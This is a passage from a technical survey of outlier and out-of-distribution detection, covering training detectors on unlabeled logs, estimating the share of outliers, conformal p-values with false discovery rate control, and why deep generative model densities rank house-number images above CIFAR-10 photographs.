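| 50% | 4.28 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

By their test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are more than 1.30 apart. The plain ratio is significantly better than the low-density detector only at π = 0.5, and significantly worse at π = 0. The hybrid with 50% has the best rank at π = 0.1 and 0.2, but its lead over the low-density detector is not significant. In theory, the ratio gives the best detector for any π above 0, but with a few hundred samples it often doesn't at π = 0.1.

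### Two mixtures and no clean sample

Particle physicists arrived at a similar result while trying to tell whether a quark or a gluon had started a jet, or spray of particles, at the Large Hadron Collider. Real jets carry no labels, and classifiers trained on simulated jets may learn errors in the simulation. In *Classification without labels*, Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) proposed training on two sets of real data that contain quark and gluon jets in different proportions, which need not be known.

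Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of q in the two sets, with f₁ > f₂. The ratio of their densities is

(f₁ r + 1 − f₁) / (f₂ r + 1 − f₂).

Its derivative with respect to r is (f₁ − f₂)/(f₂ r + 1 − f₂)², which is positive. The best classifier for separating the two sets is therefore also the best for separating p from q. The result of Blanchard and colleagues is the case f₂ = 0. In outlier detection, two logs with different shares of outliers could replace the clean sample, as long as p and q are the same in both.

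In the shifted example with shares of 80% and 20%, the log-ratio rises by 1.97 between x = 0 and x = 2, about half the full rise of 4. This rise shrinks to zero as the two shares approach each other, and if f₁ is below f₂, the log-ratio ranks points in the reverse order.

Metodiev and colleagues trained a small neural network on 150,000 simulated jets, each described by five measurements. Training on two mixtures, one with 80% quark jets and one with 20%, gave about the same ROC curve as training on pure samples. However, they built the mixtures by shuffling pure samples, so the quark jets in both had the same distribution. They noted that real quark jets differ somewhat between types of collision, and a classifier could learn that difference instead. The method also can't find a new kind of particle that is absent from both sets.

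After developing the method, they learned that a 2016 paper on label noise, co-written by Blanchard and Scott, already contained an equivalent theorem. Randomly flipping the labels of two pure samples produces two mixtures, so learning from mixtures and learning from randomly mislabeled data are the same problem.

Training the detector does not require the shares, but measuring its performance does. With two mixtures, a designer needs the shares f₁ and f₂ for some test samples to calculate both error rates. With a clean sample, the designer can measure the false alarm rate directly and needs π only for the detection rate.

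### Neural detectors trained on deployment data

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, applied the reduction to image networks with a method called WOODS. An image classifier collects unlabeled "wild" images while in use, and these images are the log. The designer then trains the network further to accept as few wild images as possible under two constraints. The network may reject at most 5% of the clean images, and its classification loss must stay below a limit, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues set at twice the original network's loss. The objective and the first constraint are those of Theorem 1. Training enforces both constraints with a penalty that grows whenever the network violates one.

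Training a network directly on counts of accepted images doesn't work, because small changes in the weights usually leave the counts unchanged. Katz-Samuels and colleagues replaced each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid, a smooth function between 0 and 1. They proved that the outlier loss still approaches its best value as the sample sizes grow, with the same factor 1/π in the bound. The proof requires a limit on the network's flexibility, and they acknowledged that deep networks tend not to satisfy such limits without further regularization.

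The smooth decision plays the role of φ(x) in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With unlimited data and no classification constraint, the best solution is therefore the ratio test at a 5% false alarm rate, which outputs only 0 or 1. Like the hinge loss, this objective identifies only one level set, so the order within the accepted inputs depends on the network. FPR95 suits the method because it measures performance at the point that training optimizes.

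Half of the CIFAR-100 training set (25,000 photographs in 100 classes) served as the clean sample. The wild set combined images from the other half with outliers, which made up 10% of the set. When these outliers came from the same source as those in the test, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.5% over five outlier datasets. The best competitor that used no wild images had 59.6%. Outlier exposure, the training method of Hendrycks and colleagues, had 18.9% when it treated the whole wild set as outliers, a good result given that 90% of those images were normal. A variant of WOODS with a separate small network for detection reached 7.8%. Classification accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.8% with WOODS and to 71.7% with outlier exposure.

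The results are much worse when the test outliers differ from those in the wild set. When the wild set's outliers came from a collection of web images, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 54.3% on the same five test datasets, which is still better than the 72.1% for the same kind of score without wild images. The theory covers only the outliers in the log, so any benefit for other outliers comes from how the network generalizes.

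Katz-Samuels and colleagues also varied π, with outliers from the web collection in both the wild set and the test. The share of outliers accepted was:

| Share of outliers in the wild set | Outlier exposure | WOODS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 72.2% | 55.5% |
| 20% | 65.4% | 49.9% |
| 50% | 53.7% | 45.0% |
| 100% | 44.3% | 45.6% |

Both methods get worse as outliers become rarer. WOODS loses less, but its advantage disappears when the wild set is pure. The validation data included known outliers, which favours all the trained detectors in these comparisons, because a designer who has only an unlabeled log does not have known outliers.

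Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, returned to the older idea of picking out likely outliers first. Their method, SAL, trains a classifier on the clean images. For each wild image, it then computes the gradient of the loss, using the predicted class as the label. The gradient shows how the network's weights would have to change to fit that image better. SAL subtracts the average gradient of the clean images and finds the single direction along which the wild gradients vary most. Wild images that lie farther out along this direction than about 95% of the clean images become candidate outliers. A second classifier then learns to separate the clean images from the candidates.

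Filtering reduces the 1/π penalty but can remove outliers that the second classifier then misses. Suppose a distance filter keeps only the inputs with |x| of at least 1.96 from the log in the shifted example. If π = 0.1, outliers rise from 10% of the log to 53% of the candidates. But the filter also removes the 48% of outliers that fall below the cut-off, so the second classifier learns to treat that region as normal. At a 5% false alarm rate, it catches at most 51.6% of the outliers, while the unfiltered ratio could reach 63.9%. Filtering does little harm when the outliers are nearly separate from the normal data, as house numbers are from photographs of objects.

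Du and colleagues proved bounds on the filter's errors under assumptions about how much the wild gradients differ from the clean ones. On CIFAR-100, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the WOODS variant.

Two methods from 2025 use the wild set differently. *LoD* deliberately gives the wild images noisy labels and separates normal images from outliers by differences in their loss. On photographs of textures, the hardest test set in its comparison, its FPR95 was lower than SAL's by 0.9 points at π = 0.1 and 3.1 points at π = 0.9. *Medix* replaces SAL's main direction of variation with a comparison based on the median gradient, which is less sensitive than an average to a minority of unusual images. It reports an average FPR95 1.3 points below that of WOODS on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points below it on CIFAR-10. SAL's gain over WOODS was larger, although the experiments may differ.

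These tests use logs that are rich in outliers. *LoD* tests outlier shares as low as 10%, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues go as low as 5%. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates WOODS and other detectors on photographs of plant diseases, uses a wild set that is about half outliers. A deployed system may meet one outlier in a hundred inputs or fewer, and the bounds require far more data at such low shares.

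## From 2010: estimating the outlier proportion and choosing a threshold

A detector trained on an unlabeled log can rank inputs well even if nobody knows π, the share of outliers in the log. But its designer must also set a threshold and decide how much to trust each flag, and some of these decisions depend on π.

### What depends on the share of outliers

The threshold for a fixed false alarm rate depends only on normal inputs. In the shifted example, where p = N(0,1) and q = N(2,1), flagging everything above 1.645 gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 63.9% at any π.

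The probability that a particular input is an outlier changes with π. So does the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. For a false alarm rate A and a detection rate D,

precision = πD / (πD + (1−π)A).

| Share of outliers π | Probability that an input at x = 2 is an outlier | Precision at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

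The density ratio at x = 2 is 7.4 in every row. When one input in a hundred is an outlier (π = 0.01), an input at x = 2 is still probably normal, and nearly nine flags in ten are false alarms. To make 90% of flags correct, the designer has to raise the cut-off to 2.79 at π = 0.1, where the detector catches 21.6% of outliers, and to 4.12 at π = 0.01, where it catches 1.7%.

A threshold based on how serious each type of error is also depends on π, but a rough value of π is often good enough. If both types are equally serious and π = 0.1, the best threshold is 2.10, and 7.0% of all decisions are wrong. A designer who wrongly assumes that π = 0.05 would choose 2.47 and get 7.4% wrong.

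Precision needs less knowledge of π than the formula suggests. The share of the log that the detector flags is F = (1−π)A + πD, and the designer can count it. Substituting F gives

precision = 1 − (1−π)A/F.

Since 1−π is at most 1, precision is at least 1 − A/F, a lower bound that doesn't contain π. At a 5% false alarm rate, the bound is 0.54 for π = 0.1, where the true precision is 0.59, and 0.105 for π = 0.01, where the true precision is 0.114. The bound is closest when outliers are rare, because 1−π is then nearly 1.

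A small π during training also affects precision less than it affects the miss rate. Blanchard and colleagues' bound for the miss rate contains the factor 1/π, while their bound for precision contains 1/F. With one outlier in a hundred and a 5% false alarm rate, 1/F is 18 and 1/π is 100.

### Correcting a classifier's probabilities

A classifier trained on samples of p and q gives probabilities that are right only for the share of outliers in its training set. Write π_t for that share. The correction multiplies the classifier's odds by a constant:

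odds in use = classifier's odds × [π/(1−π)] / [π_t/(1−π_t)].

With equal numbers of both kinds in training, the classifier's odds at x = 2 are 7.4 to 1. If π = 0.1 in use, the constant is 1/9, so the odds become 0.82 to 1, a probability of 0.45, as in the table.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula for any number of classes. It multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new class share to the old one and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula assumes inputs within each class follow the same distribution in training and in use. Medical studies often meet this assumption by design, because researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people while only a small part of the population is sick.

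The correction doesn't change the ranking, so it matters only to someone who reads the output as a probability or uses a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

A classifier trained on clean inputs against the log needs a different formula, because its odds estimate m/p (after division by the ratio of the sample sizes). The probability that x is an outlier is

1 − (1−π) p(x)/m(x).

At x = 2 with π = 0.1, m/p is 1.64 and the probability is again 0.45.

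### Estimating π with samples of both kinds

If the designer has samples of both p and q, an unlabeled log determines π. The simplest estimate uses the counts of flags. Solving F = (1−π)A + πD for π gives

π = (F − A)/(D − A).

In the shifted example, a detector with A = 5% and D = 63.9% flags 10.9% of a log in which one input in ten is an outlier, so the estimate of π is (10.9 − 5)/(63.9 − 5) = 0.10. For a log of 10,000 inputs, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.005. At π = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.004, which is 40% of π, so the estimate is much less useful.

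Saerens and colleagues proposed an iterative method that uses the probabilities instead of reducing each input to a yes or a no. It starts with the training share as a guess for π. It then corrects every probability in the log to match the current guess and takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new guess, repeating these two steps until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the log contains four readings, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the classifier was trained on equal numbers of inliers and outliers. It gives the readings outlier probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. The first update replaces the initial estimate of the outlier proportion, 0.50, with the average of these probabilities, 0.38. In a very long log with 10% outliers, the first three updates give 0.28, 0.19 and 0.14, and later ones approach 0.10.

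The method is an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, and each update raises the likelihood of the logged data. The log-likelihood is a sum of terms log((1−π)p + πq), each of which is concave in π, so the algorithm can't stop at a local maximum that isn't global, a risk Saerens and colleagues warned about for such algorithms.

They tested the method on artificial data with 20 features and two classes. A small neural network trained on 500 cases of each class, and the test sets had 1,000 cases. The averages over ten runs were:

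| True share | EM estimate | Estimate from counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both estimates are biased towards 50%, the share in the training set, and more so when the true share is extreme. This is a problem for outlier detection, where true shares are usually small. The classifier probably causes the bias. Reducing its training set to 50 cases of each class raised the EM estimate of a 20% share from 22.0% to 24.9%, while a smaller log made little difference.

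On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the EM estimates were 24.8%, 18.0% and 24.6%. On the diabetes data, correcting the probabilities with the estimated share raised the accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, and using the true share would have raised it to 78.3%.

All this requires that the outliers in the log resemble the outliers in training. Suppose the detector was trained on the shifted outliers, but the 10% of outliers in the log follow the nested distribution N(0, 0.5²). Almost none of them exceed 1.645, so the detector flags 4.5% of the log, less than its false alarm rate. The count-based estimate is −0.008, and the EM estimate falls to zero.

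### What a clean sample and a log can determine

Without outlier samples, even unlimited data may not determine π. Suppose that the designer knows p and m exactly and considers a candidate share π′. The outlier density would then have to be

q′(x) = (m(x) − (1−π′) p(x)) / π′.

This is a valid density if it is never negative, which requires 1−π′ ≤ m(x)/p(x) at every x. Every π′ between 1 − inf(m/p) and 1 therefore fits the data equally well, where inf(m/p) is the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. At π′ = 1, every logged input is an outlier and q′ = m.

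Blanchard and colleagues proposed to estimate the smallest share that fits. Since m/p = 1 − π + πr, this share is

π\* = π (1 − inf r).

It equals π if the density ratio r gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere. In both running examples r does so, far to the left for the shifted outliers and in both tails for the nested ones. The condition means that q cannot be written as a mixture with p as one of its components, which later papers call irreducibility.

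If half of q is p and π = 0.1, the smallest outlier share consistent with the data is 0.05. This overlap can be hard to notice. When p is N(0, 1) and q is N(0, 2²), the ratio q/p is 0.5 exp(3x²/8), which never falls below 0.5. So q is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and a distribution whose density is zero at x = 0. If one in ten inputs comes from q, a perfect estimator of the smallest share returns 0.05, half the true proportion.

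The smaller value still gives lower bounds on the precision and on the probability that an input is an outlier, and these bounds are at least as high as those for π = 0.

### A lower bound and a test for outliers

The share of the log that a detector accepts is W = (1−π)(1−A) + πM, as in the previous section. The miss rate M cannot be negative, so any detector gives a lower bound on π:

π ≥ 1 − W/(1−A).

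The bound is tight when the detector accepts hardly any outliers. In the shifted example, with π = 0.1 and 10,000 inputs in both the clean sample and the log, it depends on the cut-off as follows:

| Accept x below | Clean inputs accepted | Log accepted | Lower bound on π | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 95.0% | 89.1% | 0.062 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 45.2% | 0.095 | 0.013 |
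| −1 | 15.9% | 14.3% | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.100 | 0.086 |

Moving the cut-off to the left removes outliers from the accepted region, so the bound approaches the true value, but it also leaves fewer samples to count, so the noise grows. The same trade-off appears on a ROC curve for separating clean inputs from the log. The curve's slope equals the threshold on m/p, so it is 1−π at the far right, where the fewest accepted inputs remain.

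To get a bound that holds with a chosen confidence, Blanchard and colleagues add an error margin to W, subtract another from 1−A, and take the largest bound over a set of detectors. If this bound is above zero, the designer can conclude that the log contains outliers. Checking this amounts to testing whether two samples come from the same distribution.

Their margins are valid for every distribution, which makes them wide. For detectors with a single cut-off, 10,000 inputs in each sample and a confidence setting of 95%, each margin is about 0.1. The largest difference between the shares flagged in the log and in the clean sample is 0.068, at a cut-off of 1, which is too small for the test to detect. Detecting it would take more than 100,000 inputs in each sample, but if the cut-off is fixed at 1 in advance, the same difference is twelve times its standard deviation.

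A designer can get narrower margins by measuring how the test statistic varies on data without anomalies. In *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) fit the logarithm of m/p with a few Gaussian bumps and use the fitted likelihood ratio of the logged data as the test statistic. They then repeat the fit on many resampled datasets without anomalies. The smaller the share of these runs with a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the stronger the evidence that the logged data contain anomalies. They use few bumps because a flexible model also fits chance fluctuations, which raises the statistic on clean data and hides a weak signal.

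No method can guarantee a nontrivial upper limit on π for all distributions. Suppose the logged inputs follow p, except that they never fall in a range that contains one in a million normal inputs. The ratio m/p is zero in that range, so the smallest share of outliers consistent with m is 100%. But 10,000 logged inputs would look like normal ones. A test can therefore find evidence of outliers but can't show that there are none.

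For the same reason, no estimator can guarantee a given accuracy at a given sample size. Blanchard and colleagues constructed one that converges to the smallest share for every pair of distributions, but it can converge arbitrarily slowly.

### Estimators that can be computed

That estimator is infeasible in practice because it searches over very large families of regions. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) gives a practical one. For each candidate share π′, it subtracts (1−π′)p from the log and rescales what remains. If π′ is too small, the remainder has negative weight somewhere and is not a valid distribution. The method uses a kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) to represent each distribution as a vector, then measures the distance from the remainder to the nearest valid distribution. This distance is close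 to zero for candidates at or above π and grows for smaller ones. The estimate is the point where, as π′ decreases, the distance starts to rise faster than a set rate.

If the kernel can separate some of the normal inputs from all outliers, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues had to choose the critical rate by rules of thumb, and they tried two. They compared their method with three others on six standard datasets. The average absolute errors over the six were:

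| Method | 400 samples | 3,200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method, first rule | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Kernel method, second rule | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Slope of the ROC curve | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of each candidate share | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Elkan and Noto's method (2008) | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Elkan and Noto's method is exact only if p and q don't overlap, which explains why more data helped it least. The kernel method was not always best; on the mushroom data, the likelihood method had the smallest error at 3,200 samples. The unknown class made up at least 13% of every mixture in these experiments, and often more than half. An estimate with an error of 0.03 is acceptable at such proportions but useless if only 1% of inputs are outliers.

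Other estimators first train a classifier and then estimate the proportion from its output, a single number per input. *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) applies methods that statisticians developed for estimating how many of a large set of hypotheses are true.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, use the lower bound from the table above. They train a classifier to separate clean inputs from the log, then take the held-out inputs that it rates most normal. The share of the log in this group, divided by the share of the clean sample in it, estimates 1−π. They choose the group's cut-off to minimize the estimate plus its error margin. In the shifted example, with 10,000 inputs in each sample and 90% confidence, the method would accept inputs below about 0.6 and estimate π at 0.089.

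The estimate approaches the true π if some group contains a fixed share of the normal inputs and no outliers. The error is then proportional to 1/√n and inversely proportional to that share. The classifier only has to isolate one such group, which Garg and colleagues found image networks often do. It does not have to be calibrated or close to optimal.

A network that trains for too long on clean inputs against the log can memorize the log's normal inputs as outliers, which makes the group less pure. To prevent this, in each pass through the data Garg and colleagues drop the share 1−π of the log that the network scores as most normal and treat only the rest as outliers. They alternate between training this way and re-estimating π, and report that each step improves the other.

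### A false alarm rate that holds for finite samples

The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is easy to find when p is known. In practice p is unknown, so the designer sets the threshold from a finite set of normal inputs. This set should not include the inputs used to train the score, because the network may have overfit them.

Suppose that n clean inputs are set aside for calibration. For a new input x, the conformal p-value is

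(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1).

If x is normal, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that its p-value is at most 5% is at most 5%. With 99 calibration inputs and no ties, flagging x when at most four calibration scores exceed its own gives a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. This holds for any score and any p and q.

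With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n+1), so a false alarm rate of 5% requires at least 19 inputs and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. The false alarm rate for any one set varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points for 99 inputs, 0.7 for 999 and 0.2 for 9,999. A designer who will use the same threshold for years should therefore calibrate on thousands of inputs.

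### Limiting the share of false flags

When outliers are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false alarm rate is fixed. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average share of flags that are false alarms, where a run without flags counts as zero. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure keeps the FDR at or below f for N inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most fk/N, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

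Suppose four of ten inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. For f = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and so on, so the procedure flags the first four. The reasoning is the same as for the precision limit 1 − A/F. Flagging every input with a p-value up to t causes at most about Nt false alarms, so if k inputs are flagged, the share that are false alarms is about Nt/k or less.

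Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, combined this procedure with a classifier trained on the log. Their method, AdaDetect, has four steps:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part into the log, and train a classifier to separate the training part from this pool.
3. Give each logged input a p-value by comparing its score with the calibration scores.
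4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The classifier is trained on the log, so logged inputs could score differently from calibration inputs simply because only the logged inputs were used in training. AdaDetect avoids this by training the classifier on both under the same label. Training then doesn't distinguish normal logged inputs from calibration inputs, so overfitting affects both alike and their ranks stay uniform.

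Adding normal inputs to the log lowers its share of outliers but doesn't change the best ranking, since the combined pool is still a mixture of p and q. For example, adding 1,000 normal calibration inputs to a log of 1,000 inputs, 100 of them outliers, lowers the share from 10% to 5%, which gives the classifier a weaker signal to learn from.

Marandon and colleagues proved that the FDR is at most f(1−π), where π is the share of outliers among the logged inputs. The bound holds for every sample size and every classifier, provided the clean inputs and the normal inputs in the log are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same p satisfy this condition.

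The calibration part must be large enough to allow small p-values. With 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 logged inputs and f = 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. This is within the limit fk/N only when k is at least 10, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten.

They tested AdaDetect on six datasets with 4,000 clean inputs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 logged inputs, of which 100 were outliers. The target f was 10%. They compared it with an isolation forest, which learns from clean inputs only and used the same kind of p-value. The average detection rates over 100 runs were:

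| Dataset | Features | Isolation forest, clean data only | AdaDetect, random forest | AdaDetect, support vector machine | AdaDetect, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 9 | 45% | 99% | 85% | 76% |
| Credit card | 30 | 39% | 85% | 68% | 80% |
| Network intrusion | 40 | 56% | 99% | 66% | 52% |
| Mammography | 6 | 5% | 48% | 43% | 47% |
| Musk | 166 | 0% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 0% | 3% | 52% | 1% |

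The average FDR was at most 10% for every method. Detection rates varied much more, because the guarantee limits false flags but does not ensure that the detector finds any outliers. On the digits, where fours were normal and nines were outliers, a convolutional network raised AdaDetect's detection rate to 93%. A similar network trained on fours alone caught 3% of the nines. The support vector machine did best on the musk data, although its hinge loss does not lead to the density ratio even with unlimited data.

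### Adapting to the share of outliers

Because the bound includes the factor 1−π, the procedure is too strict when outliers are common. In an experiment on stars of varying brightness, Marandon and colleagues set a target of 5% on batches in which half of the stars were variable. The FDR limit was therefore 2.5%, and the procedure made fewer detections than a 5% limit would have allowed.

If the designer knew π, running the procedure at f/(1−π) would correct this. One variant, Storey–AdaDetect, estimates 1−π from the p-values themselves as

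(1 + number of p-values that are at least λ) / (N(1−λ)),

where λ is a number such as 0.5. Normal inputs have evenly spread p-values, and outliers mostly have small ones, so nearly all the large p-values come from normal inputs. In the shifted example, a p-value of at least 0.5 corresponds to x of at most 0. With π = 0.1, this region holds 45.2% of the log, which gives 0.452/0.5 = 0.905 for 1−π. This is the estimate in the row for a cut-off of 0 in the earlier table.

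With very large samples, the best score and f = 10%, the detection rates in the shifted example are:

| Share of outliers π | Plain procedure | Storey's estimate of π | Known π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.7% | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 71% | 73% |

The estimate recovers nearly all of the loss, which is small when outliers are rare. Another variant, Quantile–AdaDetect, takes the k₀-th smallest p-value as λ, where the designer chooses k₀ in advance. Marandon and colleagues proved that both variants keep the FDR at or below f for finite samples, even though the estimate of π is uncertain.

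These guarantees fail if the normal inputs in the log differ from the clean sample, for example because a sensor has drifted. The flags also depend on how the clean sample is randomly split, so a user could try many splits and report the one with the most flags. Marandon and colleagues point to a 2023 follow-up by Bashari and colleagues that combines the results of many splits and still controls the FDR. When outliers are very rare, a classifier trained on the log may do worse than a simple score based on clean data. Marandon and colleagues suggest including both kinds of score and choosing the one that flags more inputs in a trial run that uses part of the clean training data as the calibration set. The guarantee still holds because the choice treats calibration and logged inputs alike.

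## From 2018: why densities failed on images and how ratios were brought back

By 2018, neural networks could estimate the density p(x) of small photographs, so researchers could try Bishop's 1994 rule on images. The rule flags inputs with a low p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on photographs of objects gave a higher density to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of objects.

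### House numbers with a higher density than photographs

The experiments used three kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10. Glow is an invertible network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, which should follow a standard bell curve. The density of the image is the bell-curve density of that list times the factor by which the network stretches volume near the image. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, and multiplying these predicted probabilities gives the probability of the image. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code, reconstructs it and gives an approximate density.

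The usual unit for such densities is bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by 3,072, the number of values in an image. A lower figure means a higher density. The averages for Glow were:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single colour | 0.589 |

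The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image, so a typical house number has a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical test image. PixelCNN and the autoencoder also gave house numbers the higher density, and models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing. The gap was present throughout training and remained when five Glow models were averaged. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

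*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the low-density rule had an AUROC of 0.083 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, both with Glow and with PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. Changing the sign of the score would raise this to 0.917, but the score would then fail on other outliers. The low-density rule had an AUROC of 1.000 for random noise and, with Glow, 0.609 for traffic signs, so the reversed score would get 0 and 0.391.

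### The nested example solved

The nested example, where p = N(0, 1) and q = N(0, 0.5²), has the same problem. The log-ratio, log(q(x)/p(x)) = log 2 − 1.5x², and the density p(x) both fall as x moves away from zero. The ratio test therefore flags the inputs with the highest density under p, and the low-density rule ranks all inputs in exactly the wrong order.

This explains the earlier result that, at a 5% false alarm rate, the ratio test detects 10.0% of outliers and the low-density test detects 0.009%. The low-density cut-off of 1.96 is 3.92 outlier standard deviations from zero, so almost no outliers lie beyond it.

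The AUROC of the low-density rule is the probability that a random outlier is farther from zero than a random normal input. If the outlier is ½Z₁ and the normal input is Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from N(0,1), this happens when |Z₂|/|Z₁| is below ½. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the probability is (2/π) arctan(½) ≈ 0.295. The ratio ranks inputs in the reverse order, so its AUROC is about 0.705.

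Zhang and Wischik use a pair of this kind to argue that the result for house numbers is not a paradox. The average log-density under p is −½ log 2π − ½ = −1.419 for in-distribution inputs and −½ log 2π − ⅛ = −1.044 for the outliers. (Their paper prints the first term with a plus sign, which leaves the difference of 0.375 unchanged.) The density model here is perfect, so better training would not help.

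Adding coordinates makes the error larger. Suppose that each input consists of ten independent numbers, all with the nested distributions:

| Score | Detection at 5% false alarms, 1 number | 10 numbers | AUROC, 1 number | 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low density | 0.009% | practically 0% | 0.295 | 0.020 |
| Ratio | 10.0% | 89% | 0.705 | 0.980 |

Each of an image's 3,072 numbers provides a little evidence, and the density ratio adds it up. The low-density rule adds up the same evidence with the wrong sign. With this many numbers, a modest difference in spread could produce an AUROC as low as 0.083.

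House numbers do vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. Their means are similar at every pixel, and in the three colour channels their variance is 20%, 11% and 21% smaller. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-density around the common mean by a quadratic, which gives

average log-density of outliers − average log-density of normal inputs ≈ ½ × curvature × (variance of outliers − variance of normal inputs),

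summed over all directions. In the nested example with one number, the curvature is −1 and the formula gives ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375, the exact difference. For a version of Glow that stretches volume equally everywhere, they showed that the curvature is negative for any setting of the weights. House numbers therefore get the higher density however long the model trains. They also tested the prediction directly by making images greyer, which shrinks the variance, and the density rose. The derivation doesn't cover the ordinary Glow model, PixelCNN or the autoencoder, and the quadratic is a crude approximation far from the mean.

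The density p can be high at images of house numbers, where no photograph of a truck would fall, because in many dimensions the region of highest density can have a tiny volume. For example, if the 3,072 numbers in an input are independent draws from N(0,1), samples nearly always lie between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The density at the origin is about 10^667 times the density at a typical sample, but practically no sample falls near the origin.

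Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the nested example doesn't rule out errors in the trained models. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* cites a concurrent paper that assumes normal inputs and outliers don't overlap. Under that assumption, a perfect p would be zero for every image of a house number, so the failure would come from errors in the estimated density.

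One possible repair is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is far from the average in either direction. In the nested example, when each input has ten numbers, the test detects 22% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate. This is far more than the low-density rule detects but far less than the ratio's 89%. When each input has one number, the test flags the same inputs as the low-density rule.

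### Densities change with the coordinates

*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* raises an objection that applies even to low-dimensional data and perfect models. It starts from the principle that, with unlimited data, whether an input counts as an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded. An invertible transformation preserves the information in a photograph but can change its density, because squeezing points together raises the density and spreading them apart lowers it. The low-density rule and the typicality test therefore both violate the principle.

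The simplest demonstration replaces x with u, the fraction of normal inputs below x. The normal inputs are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. The low-density rule gives every input the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the outliers are. In the nested example, the density of the outliers at u is r(x), which is 2 at u = 0.5 and 0.006 at u = 0.975. Since the normal density is 1, the ratio is still r(x), and the ratio test's AUROC is still 0.705. The same construction works for inputs with many coordinates if each coordinate is replaced with its rank given the earlier ones.

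A designer can also impose almost any ranking. Choose a continuous positive score s(x) that stays above some positive number, and replace x with

z = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt.

The new scale stretches distances near x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so dividing p(x) by that factor gives the new density, s(x). For an image, rescaling one of its 3,072 numbers this way is enough to get this density.

If p = N(0,1) and s = 1/p, the density on the new scale is 2.5 at the point that was x = 0 and 18.5 at the point that was x = 2. The most common readings now have the lowest density, and the low-density rule on this scale is the best detector for the nested example.

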